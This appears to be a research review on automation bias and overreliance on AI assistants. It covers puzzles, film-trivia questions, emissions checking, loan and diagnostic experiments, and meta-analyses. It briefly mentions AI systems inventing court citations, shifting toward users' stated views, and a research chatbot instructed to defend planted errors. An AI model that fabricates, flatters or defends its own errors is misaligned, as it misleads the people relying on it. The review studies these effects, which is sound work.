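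*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics that examined physicians' final notes. Some patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the specialists' notes on those patients from notes on patients who had not used it, and the classifier did no better than chance. They call this compelling evidence that physicians were not directly adopting the model's content. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, at least of a kind that would change the notes as a group. But accepting a wrong assessment in one case out of fifty would hardly affect the average note, and even frequent copying would be difficult to detect if the chatbot's assessments usually matched what specialists would have written without it.

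## How often do other users follow a generative assistant's mistakes?

In experiments outside medicine, people asked a chatbot for help, and when its answer was wrong, they usually adopted it, in one experiment four times out of five. Many would have made a mistake without the chatbot too, so these rates exaggerate the harm it did. There is less evidence from real work, because researchers there rarely know which of an assistant's answers were wrong.

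### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

Some participants worked alone, while others had a chat window next to each puzzle, connected to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could use as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short justification each time. The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory. Those with the assistant consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its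 right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, reports that participants accepted incorrect answers 80% of the time, but doesn't mention that this covers only the puzzles on which they consulted the assistant. They consulted it on 53% of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong, so they followed its wrong answer on about 42% of all the puzzles where it was set to be wrong.

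| Share of puzzles solved | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, people without the assistant got 54% of the puzzles wrong, presumably often with the same tempting answer the model gave. If participants who consulted the assistant would otherwise have done as well as everyone else, they would have made about 54 of every 80 mistakes they adopted anyway, and the assistant caused the other 26 or so. That is still a large effect, lowering their accuracy on those puzzles from about 46% to 20% at most.

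The assistant was wrong about half the time, yet participants with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, slightly more than those who worked alone. They also rated their confidence higher, at an average of 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without the assistant. Participants who saw more wrong answers were not significantly less confident, so they seem to have had little idea how often the assistant was wrong.

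Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. They regard it as broader than automation bias because a person who surrenders stops deliberating altogether. Their experiments cannot establish that difference, because they did not observe how participants reasoned. They counted every wrong answer that participants followed as surrender, and every successful override as a more strategic use of the tool. Someone who had already settled on 10 cents and asked the assistant to confirm it would count as having surrendered. The experiments do measure overreliance well, since the model's errors were random and an unaided group solved the same puzzles.

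### Payment, feedback and time limits

The third experiment had 450 online participants. About half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group overrode 42% of the wrong answers they had requested from the assistant, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the right answers (92% against 88%), so they had become better at telling good advice from bad rather than just more sceptical.

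But paid participants did better when the assistant was wrong mainly because payment and feedback made them better at the puzzles in general. Each participant solved one puzzle without the assistant, and 64% of the paid group got it right, compared with 42% of the control group. Relative to those baselines, a wrong answer from the assistant lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points in the paid group and 12 in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm from wrong answers.

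The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Participants learned from the feedback within minutes that the assistant was often wrong, which most users of a real chatbot would take much longer to learn. The feedback was also far clearer than what physicians got in the drug experiments by Vinas and colleagues.

In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered accuracy but hardly changed how often people followed the wrong answers they had asked for (72% with the limit, 75% without). The pathology experts studied by Rosbach and colleagues also did not switch to wrong estimates more often under time pressure. Differences between people seem to matter more than time pressure. Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test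 were less likely to.

### Fewer people admit that they don't know

Someone who doesn't know an answer can often do best by saying so, but Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people did this. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested it in five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions so that a language model called Step 3.5 Flash would make up an answer, which it almost always did.

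In Studies 1a and 1b, participants without AI declined 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could ask the model declined 6% and 3%. Studies 2 to 4 added a payment rule for half the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Studies 3 and 4, these participants saw a reminder of the rule at every question. Study 4 also displayed the model's answer automatically instead of waiting for people to ask.

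| Study | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Unpaid participants with AI got about a third as many questions right as those without it. In Study 3, their share of wrong answers rose from 40% without AI to 87% with it. About 30 of those 47 percentage points replaced "I don't know" responses, and the other 17 replaced right answers. The AI therefore displaced things people remembered or could have guessed, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge.

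Participants in Study 2 also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Unpaid participants averaged 30 without AI and 76 with it, and paid participants averaged 38 and 74. People without AI had a fairly realistic sense of how little they knew, while those with AI were very confident in answers that were nearly all wrong.

Payment helped a little in Study 3. It reduced the number of questions on which people consulted the AI from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, and they declined more often and got more right. But they still did much worse than people without AI. Under the payment rule, paid participants with AI lost about six cents per question on average and those without it lost half a cent, while someone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

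Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would increase "I don't know" answers less when AI was available, but none of the three studies confirmed this. In Studies 3 and 4, payment raised the share of questions people declined to answer by four to nine percentage points, whether or not they had AI. The stakes were tiny, so larger ones might close more of the gap.

### Questions chosen because the AI gets them wrong

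Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people could not have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong, but the participants did not know that. Many had probably had good answers from chatbots before, including about films, and nothing on the screen indicated that these questions were exceptions. If it is reasonable to rely on a tool that is usually right, it is still reasonable when a researcher has secretly picked the cases where it fails.

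Unpaid participants also had no reason to decline to answer. They faced no penalty for a wrong answer, so repeating the AI's guess was at least as good as leaving a blank. The paid groups provide a better test, but even under the payment rule it made sense to give any answer that was more likely to be right than wrong. A participant who had forgotten the uniform could reasonably have thought the AI's suggestion met that standard. The strongest evidence of overreliance is the loss of right answers, because those participants had some knowledge of their own to weigh against the AI's suggestion. Even they may have been unsure enough that switching to the AI's answer seemed sensible.

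The choice of questions also means that the fall in accuracy can't be used as an estimate for everyday use. If an assistant were right on most questions, the same willingness to follow it would raise people's scores. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but they were frequently right on the others. Participants using one of those models might well have scored higher than the group without AI.

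The fall in "I don't know" answers is more likely to carry over to assistants that are usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test this, but their participants could judge the AI only from its wording and their own memories, and a right answer would have looked much the same. A fluent answer seems to make people feel that they know enough to respond. That feeling would usually do no harm with a reliable assistant, but it removes the doubt that might have led people to check an unreliable one.

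### When rejecting a suggestion means more work

Users of an assistant often have to replace output they reject, and this extra work could tempt them to let errors pass. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 people who checked greenhouse gas emissions figures. Participants saw ten tables from company reports, each with a value that had supposedly come from an AI system, and marked the value as correct or incorrect. Half had to enter the right value whenever they marked one as incorrect. The researchers had prepared all the values by hand and based the wrong ones on mistakes language models had made with similar tables.

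Having to correct a value in order to reject it made people accept more wrong values, as expected, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66% for people who could reject a value with one click. The effort of correcting differs from the effort of checking because it affects only people who have already decided that something is wrong. It seems to have discouraged them from acting on weak suspicions, many of which were mistaken. The same requirement could still do harm in a task where a missed error is much worse than a false alarm.

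People caught most errors that they could find by comparing the value with the table, including 82% of altered digits and about 77% of values from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. They also rejected one correct value 79% of the time, because recognising it as correct required knowledge of how companies account for electricity. No group worked without suggestions, so some of these failures may reflect the difficulty of the tables rather than any influence from the supposed AI.

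Whether the first three values were all right or all wrong made no difference to how people judged the other seven. In the life-support simulator, by contrast, students who had met an early wrong diagnosis checked more thoroughly afterwards. Annotators who did not notice the early errors had no reason to become more careful. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants also made no difference. People who had expressed more scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors, which helped them in a set where four of the seven scored values were wrong. They were also more likely to reject right values, which would reduce their accuracy more with a more accurate tool.

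### How people handle answers with planted errors

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* examined extended exchanges with a chatbot, which neither the annotation task nor the film questions involved. In the experiment, 77 people worked with a chatbot for up to 15 minutes at a time while a browser extension recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting. They ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word science article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted false information in the chatbot's answers, including 11 errors about the article and 20 about the trip, and instructed it to defend the errors if anyone objected.

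The researchers then looked at how the people whose work the errors affected most had behaved. In the trip-planning task, these people typically pasted text five or six times within a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing it. People who kept fewer errors pasted one to three times, sometimes revised the text afterwards, and tended to read the task carefully before consulting the chatbot. In the ranking task, they read the chatbot's answer once and then ranked the items themselves, while the more reliant participants went back to the chatbot for one item after another.

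Nine of the more reliant participants paused over the chatbot's ranking and typed follow-up questions or objections, for example asking why salt tablets were useful or pointing out that there is no air on the moon. One participant reported that after discussing a disagreement with the chatbot, "it convinced me". These people had noticed a problem, but their checking was less careful than it looked because they took the problem back to the system that had caused it. The chatbot had instructions to defend its errors, so this kind of checking was probably less useful in the experiment than it would be with an ordinary assistant, which might correct itself.

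These patterns are correlations, and some have innocent explanations. Participants were told to use the chatbot and had little time, so someone who pasted whole paragraphs may have been trying to finish rather than trusting the text. The researchers found the patterns by sorting short stretches of recorded activity into 154 clusters and interpreting the 18 associated with especially high or low overreliance. Another group of users might produce different clusters. The experiment is more useful for suggesting what careless use looks like than for estimating how common it is.

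### Programmers and lawyers

Programmers can often test an assistant's output by running it, so they should find many errors soon after accepting them. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched seven students and seven professional developers work on their own projects for an hour each while thinking aloud. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as editing a line or adopting a suggestion, and classified 48.8% of them as biased. Actions that involved a language model were more likely to be biased than the rest, and developers later undid, redid or discarded 29.4% of them.

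Only some of this is automation bias. Zhou and colleagues worked with 90 biases in 15 categories, most of which have nothing to do with deferring to a machine. The closest category appears to be "suggester preference", which affected 12.6% of the actions involving a language model, compared with 19.3% for "instant gratification". The researchers judged bias from what developers did and said, and with a list this broad, half of a person's ordinary working decisions can count as biased.

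A reversal may also mean either that a developer accepted bad code too quickly and lost time, or that the developer quickly checked a suggestion by trying it and sensibly discarded it when it failed. The most serious mistakes would not appear among the reversals. A security flaw in code that runs normally gives a developer no reason to go back, and a one-hour session is too short for anyone to discover it. The study therefore shows that working with an assistant involves a lot of backtracking, but it does not estimate how many security or quality errors remain in finished software.

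Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, recall the US case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers submitted a filing that cited court decisions an AI system had invented. A federal court sanctioned them. This is a clear commission error, because the lawyers could have found the problem by looking up the decisions, which is part of their ordinary work. It also shows that people may not check an assistant's output even when checking is easy.

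Such cases are weak evidence of how often users follow an assistant's mistakes. Courts and opposing lawyers discover an invented decision when they try to read it, so this type of error is unusually easy to catch. A count of sanctioned lawyers would miss those who caught the invention before filing and those who relied on a real decision that the assistant had misdescribed. Calculating a rate would also require the number of filings that lawyers prepare with AI, which courts do not generally record. A growing count could mean that more lawyers use AI or that more judges check.

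### How often do users question an answer in real conversations?

Biswas and Lin also studied 489,283 real exchanges, each made up of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. Some came from conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or Perplexity that people had shared publicly, and the rest from ChatGPT users who had agreed to contribute theirs to research. In 368,644 of the exchanges, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users visibly questioned 28.7% of these answers, either by asking for support ("What is your source?") or by disputing them.

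Much of the questioning occurred in a minority of conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14%) or information (12%) than when they wanted help with writing (5%). Technical users probably find out sooner that an answer is wrong, because the suggested fix does not work.

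Assistants rarely gave users a source to inspect. About 32% of the answers referred to research, experts or another authority, although a small audit suggests that the true figure is nearer 21%. Only 1.3% contained a web address. Some links may have been lost when people exported the conversations, but these figures suggest that a user who wanted to check a claim usually had to find a source independently or ask the assistant again.

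Users did not necessarily accept the other 71% of answers uncritically. Biswas and Lin classed a reply as accepting if the user carried on without visible doubt. Such a user may have checked the answer by following a link or searching elsewhere, which the records do not include, or may have carried on because the answer was obviously right. Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the answers were correct, so nobody can divide the exchanges into overreliance, underreliance and appropriate reliance. Some of the users who disputed an answer were presumably wrong themselves.

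The 28.7% is also only an estimate. A language model sorted the replies, and one person checked a sample of those it had marked as questioning. That person agreed with about nine in ten but did not look for cases the model had missed. People may also be more likely to share a conversation publicly if it contains a striking mistake or an argument, which would make users look more sceptical than they normally are.

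The method also leaves out every answer that received no reply. If most conversations end with the assistant's answer, this excludes close to 98,000 answers, about one in six, not counting those in conversations with only one answer. These may be the answers that matter most, because a user who has what they need stops typing and acts on it. But a user who gives up on the chatbot and looks elsewhere also stops typing, and the two look the same in a chat log.

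## Is the bias stronger with generative assistants than with older tools?

Nobody has yet shown that automation bias is stronger with generative assistants than with older tools. People often follow a language model's mistakes, but pilots, doctors and radiologists also followed the mistakes of much older tools. A fair comparison would give two similar groups the same right and wrong advice, one from a language model and the other from a conventional aid. No published experiment appears to have done exactly that, although one on loan decisions comes close.

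### The main studies side by side

The table shows how often people were right when the advice was wrong or missing, and what the researchers compared that figure with. The first six rows cover decision-support tools and the last four generative assistants.

| Study and users | Tool | Share of advice wrong | Right when advice was wrong | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, 80 students | Monitoring aid | 12 of 100 events | 59% (unannounced events) | 97%, separate group without the aid |
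| Goddard's four pooled studies, clinicians | Mostly electrocardiogram readings | Wrong cases only | 46% | 58%, without the software |
| Lyell and colleagues, 120 medical students | Prescribing alerts | All cases in one of three conditions | 22% (unsafe medicines) | 51%, same students without alerts |
| Alberdi and colleagues, 39 mammogram readers | Computer-aided detection | 20 of 30 cancers missed | 21% (unmarked cancers) | 46%, separate group without the software |
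| Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists | Suggested category | 12 of 40 | 20% to 46%, by experience | 80% to 82% with right suggestions |
| Taib and colleagues, 10 mammogram readers | Commercial AI system | 28 of 60 | 39% (missed cancers) | 71%, same readers without AI |
| Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians | ChatGPT-4o | 3 of 6 | About 57% (estimated score) | 85% with unmodified advice |
| Chanda and colleagues, 46 physicians | CORA | 92 of 736 | 34% | 52%, same physicians' first answers |
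| Shaw and Nave, 359 people | GPT-4o | About half | 32% | 46%, separate group without AI |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 3, unpaid | Step 3.5 Flash | Nearly all | 11% | 28%, separate group without AI |

The rows for Dratsch and colleagues and Qazi and colleagues have no unaided baseline. The 57% is an estimate based on a loss of about 28 points on the three flawed cases, as implied by the 14-point average difference. The unadjusted averages differ by 11.6 points, which would put the loss nearer 23. A later trial with a similar design, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also has no unaided baseline because it tested a safeguard, and both groups of physicians could consult wrong recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on half of the cases.

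In the other eight rows, neither kind of tool shows clearly larger losses when they are measured as a share of the comparison group's right answers. Wrong or missing advice reduced right answers by 20% to 56% with older tools and by 31% to 61% with generative assistants, and those ranges overlap heavily. The older tools look worse in percentage points, with drops of 12 to 38 compared with 14 to 18 for generative assistants, but people can only lose right answers that they would otherwise have given. Skitka's students noticed nearly every event when they worked unaided, so they had more to lose than people answering the film questions, who got only 28% right without AI.

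Even this measure depends on who is counted. The 31% for Shaw and Nave's puzzles covers everyone who had the assistant, including the many who didn't consult it on a given puzzle. Among those who did, the loss was probably about 56%, which would move the experiment from the bottom of the generative range almost to the top. The cases also differ. Alberdi and colleagues chose cancers that the software had missed, and Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that a model would get wrong. The physicians who used CORA had to commit to an answer before seeing its advice, which probably made them harder to sway.

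With an ordinary chatbot, it isn't clear which cases involve wrong advice, because the advice depends on the conversation. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people improved with a model's help even on questions that the model could not solve alone. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, raised their scores by 16 percentage points on average, and GPT-4o raised them by 24. A doctor gets no help from an alert that fails to appear, but a chatbot that would have given the wrong answer can still supply a useful fact or respond to an objection.

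### The closest direct tests

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, had 306 people decide whether loan applicants were creditworthy. "XAI" stands for explainable AI, methods that show why a system made a prediction. Participants judged ten applications alone, then saw a conventional model's predictions, which were right 70% of the time, and could change their answers. All five groups saw predictions from the same model, but the software explained them differently. One group got no explanation and another got a dashboard of charts. Two groups used scripted chatbots, one of which also commented on the reasons participants had given for their own decisions. The last group could ask any question of a GPT-4-based assistant that used the same explanation methods as the dashboard.

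| Explanation | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Switched to right advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 35% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| Scripted chatbot | 23% | 60% | 67% |
| Scripted chatbot with comments on reasons | 26% | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4 assistant | 11% | 48% | 63% |

The results suggest that a language model can make overreliance worse. People with the GPT-4 assistant gave up more of their right answers than people with the dashboard, a statistically significant difference. Both groups switched answers in 57% of their disagreements with the model, but the GPT-4 group was worse at choosing when to switch. That group also took longer, averaging 62 minutes compared with 34, so haste is an unlikely explanation.

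Still, most of the drop in the first column came with the dashboard, without a chatbot. The GPT-4 assistant's results did not differ statistically significantly from those of the simpler scripted chatbot. Each person met only three wrong predictions, so individual rates are very coarse. He and colleagues also added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan. The assistant only explained predictions that another model had made, so the experiment tests adding a fluent explainer to a conventional aid, not replacing the aid with a language model.

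Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, gave 90 people either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on GPT-3.5. In each of five tasks, participants had to find out which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. People with the language model finished faster, and they were about as accurate as the others when its information was reliable. The last task included a Toyota 4Runner, for which the model tended to report the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, and people with the model relied too much on this wrong information. The study compared an answer with a list of sources rather than two kinds of advice, because a search engine doesn't recommend a car.

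### What do meta-analyses add?

A larger body of evidence compares people working with AI, people working alone and AI working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. They used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. They published a similar analysis in 2024, mostly of older kinds of AI.

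| People with AI, compared with | Mostly older AI (2024) | Generative AI (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| The better of people alone or AI alone | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

The difference in the second row is too uncertain to show that people work less well with generative AI than with older systems. The 95% confidence interval for the newer estimate, 0.18 to 0.52 worse, includes the older figure, and leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the estimate to 0.20. Only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, and their results varied widely.

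These averages also don't measure automation bias, because a team can fall short of its better member when the person either accepts bad advice or rejects good advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) quotes a breakdown from the 2024 analysis that helps distinguish the two. The combination outperformed people by 0.46 where they were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. If too much deference were the main problem, the losses should have appeared where people were better, because following the AI would do the most harm there. They appeared where the AI was better, which suggests that people failed to use good advice. The physicians who used CORA also got more questions wrong by ignoring its right answers than by following its wrong ones.

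### Why might generative assistants be different?

In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) names two features that distinguish a language model's advice from that of older aids. The advice comes with fluent explanations, and it covers every subject in the same voice, so users may get advice in fields where they have no way to check it. The bias might also be stronger because of what the assistant delivers, how it fails and when people use it. Researchers have partly tested a few of these reasons and have not tested the others.

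Fluent prose may make the bias stronger with generative assistants, but researchers have only partly tested this. DHInsights describes an experiment at the MIT Media Lab in which people read answers to medical questions without knowing whether a doctor or AI had written them. They preferred the AI answers, even when these contained errors. Since they did not know the source, the preference must have come from the text and not from faith in AI. However, people may not act on the advice they prefer. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person, or received no advice. They rated the chatbot as more convincing and trustworthy than the human adviser, but donation decisions did not differ across the three groups.

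*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) provides evidence against persuasive argument as the main cause. People followed the chatbot's advice on a moral question even when it gave no reasons, which is roughly the kind of advice an older tool provides. The tasks in this experiment and the one on donations had no right answer, so the results show what influences people but not whether fluent prose makes them miss mistakes.

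Automation bias is probably stronger when a tool answers the whole task, though this has been tested with older tools. A mark on a mammogram leaves the radiologist to decide what the spot is, while a chatbot can provide the diagnosis, the reasons and the letter to the patient. In Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, wrong information did more harm when the aid also recommended what to do. The equivalent test with a language model would give some people a finished answer and others only the relevant facts. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and generative AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, but the studies in that comparison differed in other ways too.

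Chatbot answers often come without a separate source to check them against, but the effect of this difference has been only partly tested. In the earlier studies, Skitka's students had accurate gauges on the same screen as the aid, and the medical students could open a drug reference from the prescribing page. The car-buying experiment is the nearest test, because search results let people see whether several sources agree. But the two groups also saw different information, so the missing sources are only one possible explanation for the result. Skitka's students still followed most of the wrong directives despite having the gauges, so giving people a way to check does not guarantee that they will avoid errors.

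Unlike a conventional alert, a language model's answer depends on how the user asks. Okumura gave four models statistics that showed a correlation without establishing a cause. Their answers included a warning about this in 92% to 100% of trials when the prompt called for academic scrutiny, but in only 7% to 18% when it called for practical advice. A one-sentence request to reconsider the causal relationship brought the warning back in at least 71% of cases. A manager who asks what to do will see fewer warnings than a researcher who asks what the data prove. This should make weak advice harder to notice, but the experiment tested only models, not people acting on the answers. A model can also shift towards a view that the user has already expressed, which matters for safeguards that require users to give their own answer first.

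**Use on request (weakly tested).** Many assistants respond only when asked, which limits exposure to their advice, whereas alerts appear whether or not anyone wants them. According to NEJM Clinician, about 30% of the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues did not consult ChatGPT at all. But people probably ask when they are unsure, which is when they are least able to recognise a wrong answer. In the film experiments, unpaid participants got 11% of the questions right when they had to request the AI's answer and 7% when it appeared automatically. This gap is weak evidence because the figures come from separate studies. Participants who had to ask did so on more than five questions out of six, so this requirement offers little protection when asking is so easy.

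### Can users learn where an assistant fails?

An assistant's mistakes may also be harder to anticipate. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the abilities of leading systems "jagged" because the systems excel at some difficult tasks and fail at some simple ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this unevenness with 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and 18 models answered each question six times.

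The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers. The five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. Failing one variant was only weakly related to failing the others. Among the top twelve models, most groups of four variants with any failure had failures on only one variant. Someone who has seen an assistant solve a problem therefore can't be sure that it will solve a nearly identical one.

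People's sense of difficulty is also a poor guide to where models fail. Across 19 types of question, models tended to do best on the types that people found hardest. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, and did well at counting objects, where the models often failed. By contrast, the cancers that older mammography software missed were mostly ones that readers also found hard. A chatbot's mistakes on easy questions should be easier to catch, but people have little reason to check the answer to an easy question. Whether this increases or reduces automation bias is unknown, because Kelly and colleagues tested models and not people using them.

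The benchmark also exaggerates how unreliable models are in ordinary work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. Asking a model again would expose some mistakes, but on average about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and on those it would probably repeat the error.

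Older tools can also fail unpredictably, though unstable errors may be more common with language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a hospital system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that scored 0.63 in an outside evaluation, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Staff had not detected the problem in routine use.

### When is an imperfect aid still worth having?

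An aid can cause automation bias and still improve people's work overall. Let e be the share of cases with wrong advice, g the average gain in accuracy on cases with right advice, and h the average loss on cases with wrong advice. The aid adds (1 − e)g and takes away eh, so it raises overall accuracy when

(1 − e)g > eh, or equivalently e < g ÷ (g + h)

The right-hand side of the second version is the break-even point, the share of wrong advice at which gains and losses cancel out. In Skitka's experiment, aided students got 11.18 more events right than unaided students on the 88 events with right advice, so g is 11.18 ÷ 88, or 0.127. They got 6.18 fewer right on the other 12 events, so h is 6.18 ÷ 12, or 0.515. The break-even point is g ÷ (g + h), which is 0.127 ÷ 0.642, or about 20%. The aid was wrong on 12% of events, so aided students got more events right overall than unaided students.

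That estimate includes the six points that unaided students seem to have received automatically on the events with misleading directives. If they would have got 82% of those events right, as they did on ordinary events, the break-even point rises to about 23%.

The same calculation works for three other experiments:

| Experiment | Gain with right advice (g) | Loss with wrong advice (h) | Break-even share of wrong advice |
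|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, monitoring aid | 12.7 points | 51.5 points | 20% |
| Lyell and colleagues, unsafe medicines | 40.8 points | 28.7 points | 59% |
| Chanda and colleagues, CORA | 16.1 points | 18.5 points | 47% |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 25.2 points | 14.3 points | 64% |

The value of an aid depends as much on the user's own ability as on the tendency to defer, so a high break-even point does not mean that people resisted wrong advice. Shaw and Nave's participants followed 80% of the wrong answers they requested, yet on average they would have gained from an assistant that was wrong more than half the time. Most of them could not solve the puzzles alone, so correct answers helped them a lot and wrong ones did little harm. Skitka's students could do nearly everything unaided, so even a fairly accurate aid was barely worthwhile for them.

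The formula also weights all mistakes equally. If losing a right answer to wrong advice does five times as much harm as gaining one does good, the break-even point for Skitka's aid drops from 20% to about 5%, and an aid that is wrong 12% of the time does more harm than good. A hospital would have to set that weight case by case, since a missed emergency and an unnecessary phone call both count as errors in an accuracy score. It would also have to count the time the aid saves, which the formula leaves out.

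### What happens as mistakes become rarer?

These calculations assume that people would behave the same way however often the aid failed, which is probably wrong. In the life-support simulator, participants checked more if they had met an early wrong diagnosis, and Lyell and colleagues cite evidence that people notice failures less often when automation is highly reliable. There is less evidence for generative assistants. Early mistakes made no difference to the people who checked emissions figures in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, and none of the generative experiments in the first table followed users over weeks to see whether they checked an accurate assistant less.

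Checking less can be sensible when an assistant makes fewer mistakes. If each check takes five minutes and the assistant is wrong on 12% of answers, someone who checks every answer spends about 40 minutes for each mistake found. If it is wrong on 2%, they spend more than four hours. That effort is worthwhile for a drug dose but not for a restaurant recommendation. The danger is that, out of habit, people will check drug doses as little as restaurant recommendations.

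Checking less can do only limited harm, because people cannot lose more right answers than they would have given unaided. Suppose the aid in Skitka's study had been wrong on 6% of events instead of 12%, and the students had stopped checking altogether. They would have lost at most 5.9 right answers per 100 events to wrong advice, slightly fewer than the 6.2 they actually lost. Less checking could therefore have cancelled most, but not all, of the benefit of halving the errors.

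A better assistant could cause more automation bias if users who had been checking its answers began to copy them. The physicians with CORA lost right answers to its mistakes in 2.3 of every 100 decisions. If CORA had made half as many mistakes on similar questions and the physicians had simply copied its answers, that number would have risen to about 3.3. Their accuracy would also have risen, from 82.6% to about 94%, because they would have stopped rejecting CORA's right answers. An organisation that tracks only the mistakes people copy from the assistant could miss this improvement and conclude that results were getting worse.

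A low error rate is less reassuring when answers are long. If an assistant gets 98% of claims right and its mistakes are independent, a twelve-claim answer has a 78% chance of being entirely right. Small differences between models grow in the same way. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries but by 29.4 points when all 16 answers had to be right. Users who judge an assistant by how rarely they notice mistakes may therefore trust its longer answers too much.

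Over time, people may also lose the skill they need to catch mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. The study had no control group, so something else may have caused the drop. If skills do fade, the break-even formula becomes misleading. People who can do less unaided gain more from right advice and lose less to wrong advice, so the aid would look more valuable the more it had weakened their skills.

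## Does it help to make people decide before they see the tool's answer?

In some experiments, making people think before accepting advice led them to follow wrong advice less often. It did not make them more accurate overall, and researchers have rarely tested it on mistakes made by generative assistants.

Suppose the doctor with the 100 X-rays had to type "fracture" or "no fracture" before the software would display its answer. Her entry would record her own judgment before the tool could influence it, and would guard against anchoring, because she could not use the tool's answer as her starting point. If the two answers differed, she would see the conflict and have a reason to look again, whereas someone who sees the tool's answer first may never find out that they would have disagreed with it.

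Telling people to look first is a much weaker rule than making them record a decision first. Mammogram readers with computer-aided detection were told to look first, yet those in Alberdi and colleagues' experiment recalled fewer patients whose cancers the software had not marked than unaided readers did. A reader who has only a vague suspicion about a spot, and has written nothing down, can drop it without noticing that they have changed their mind.

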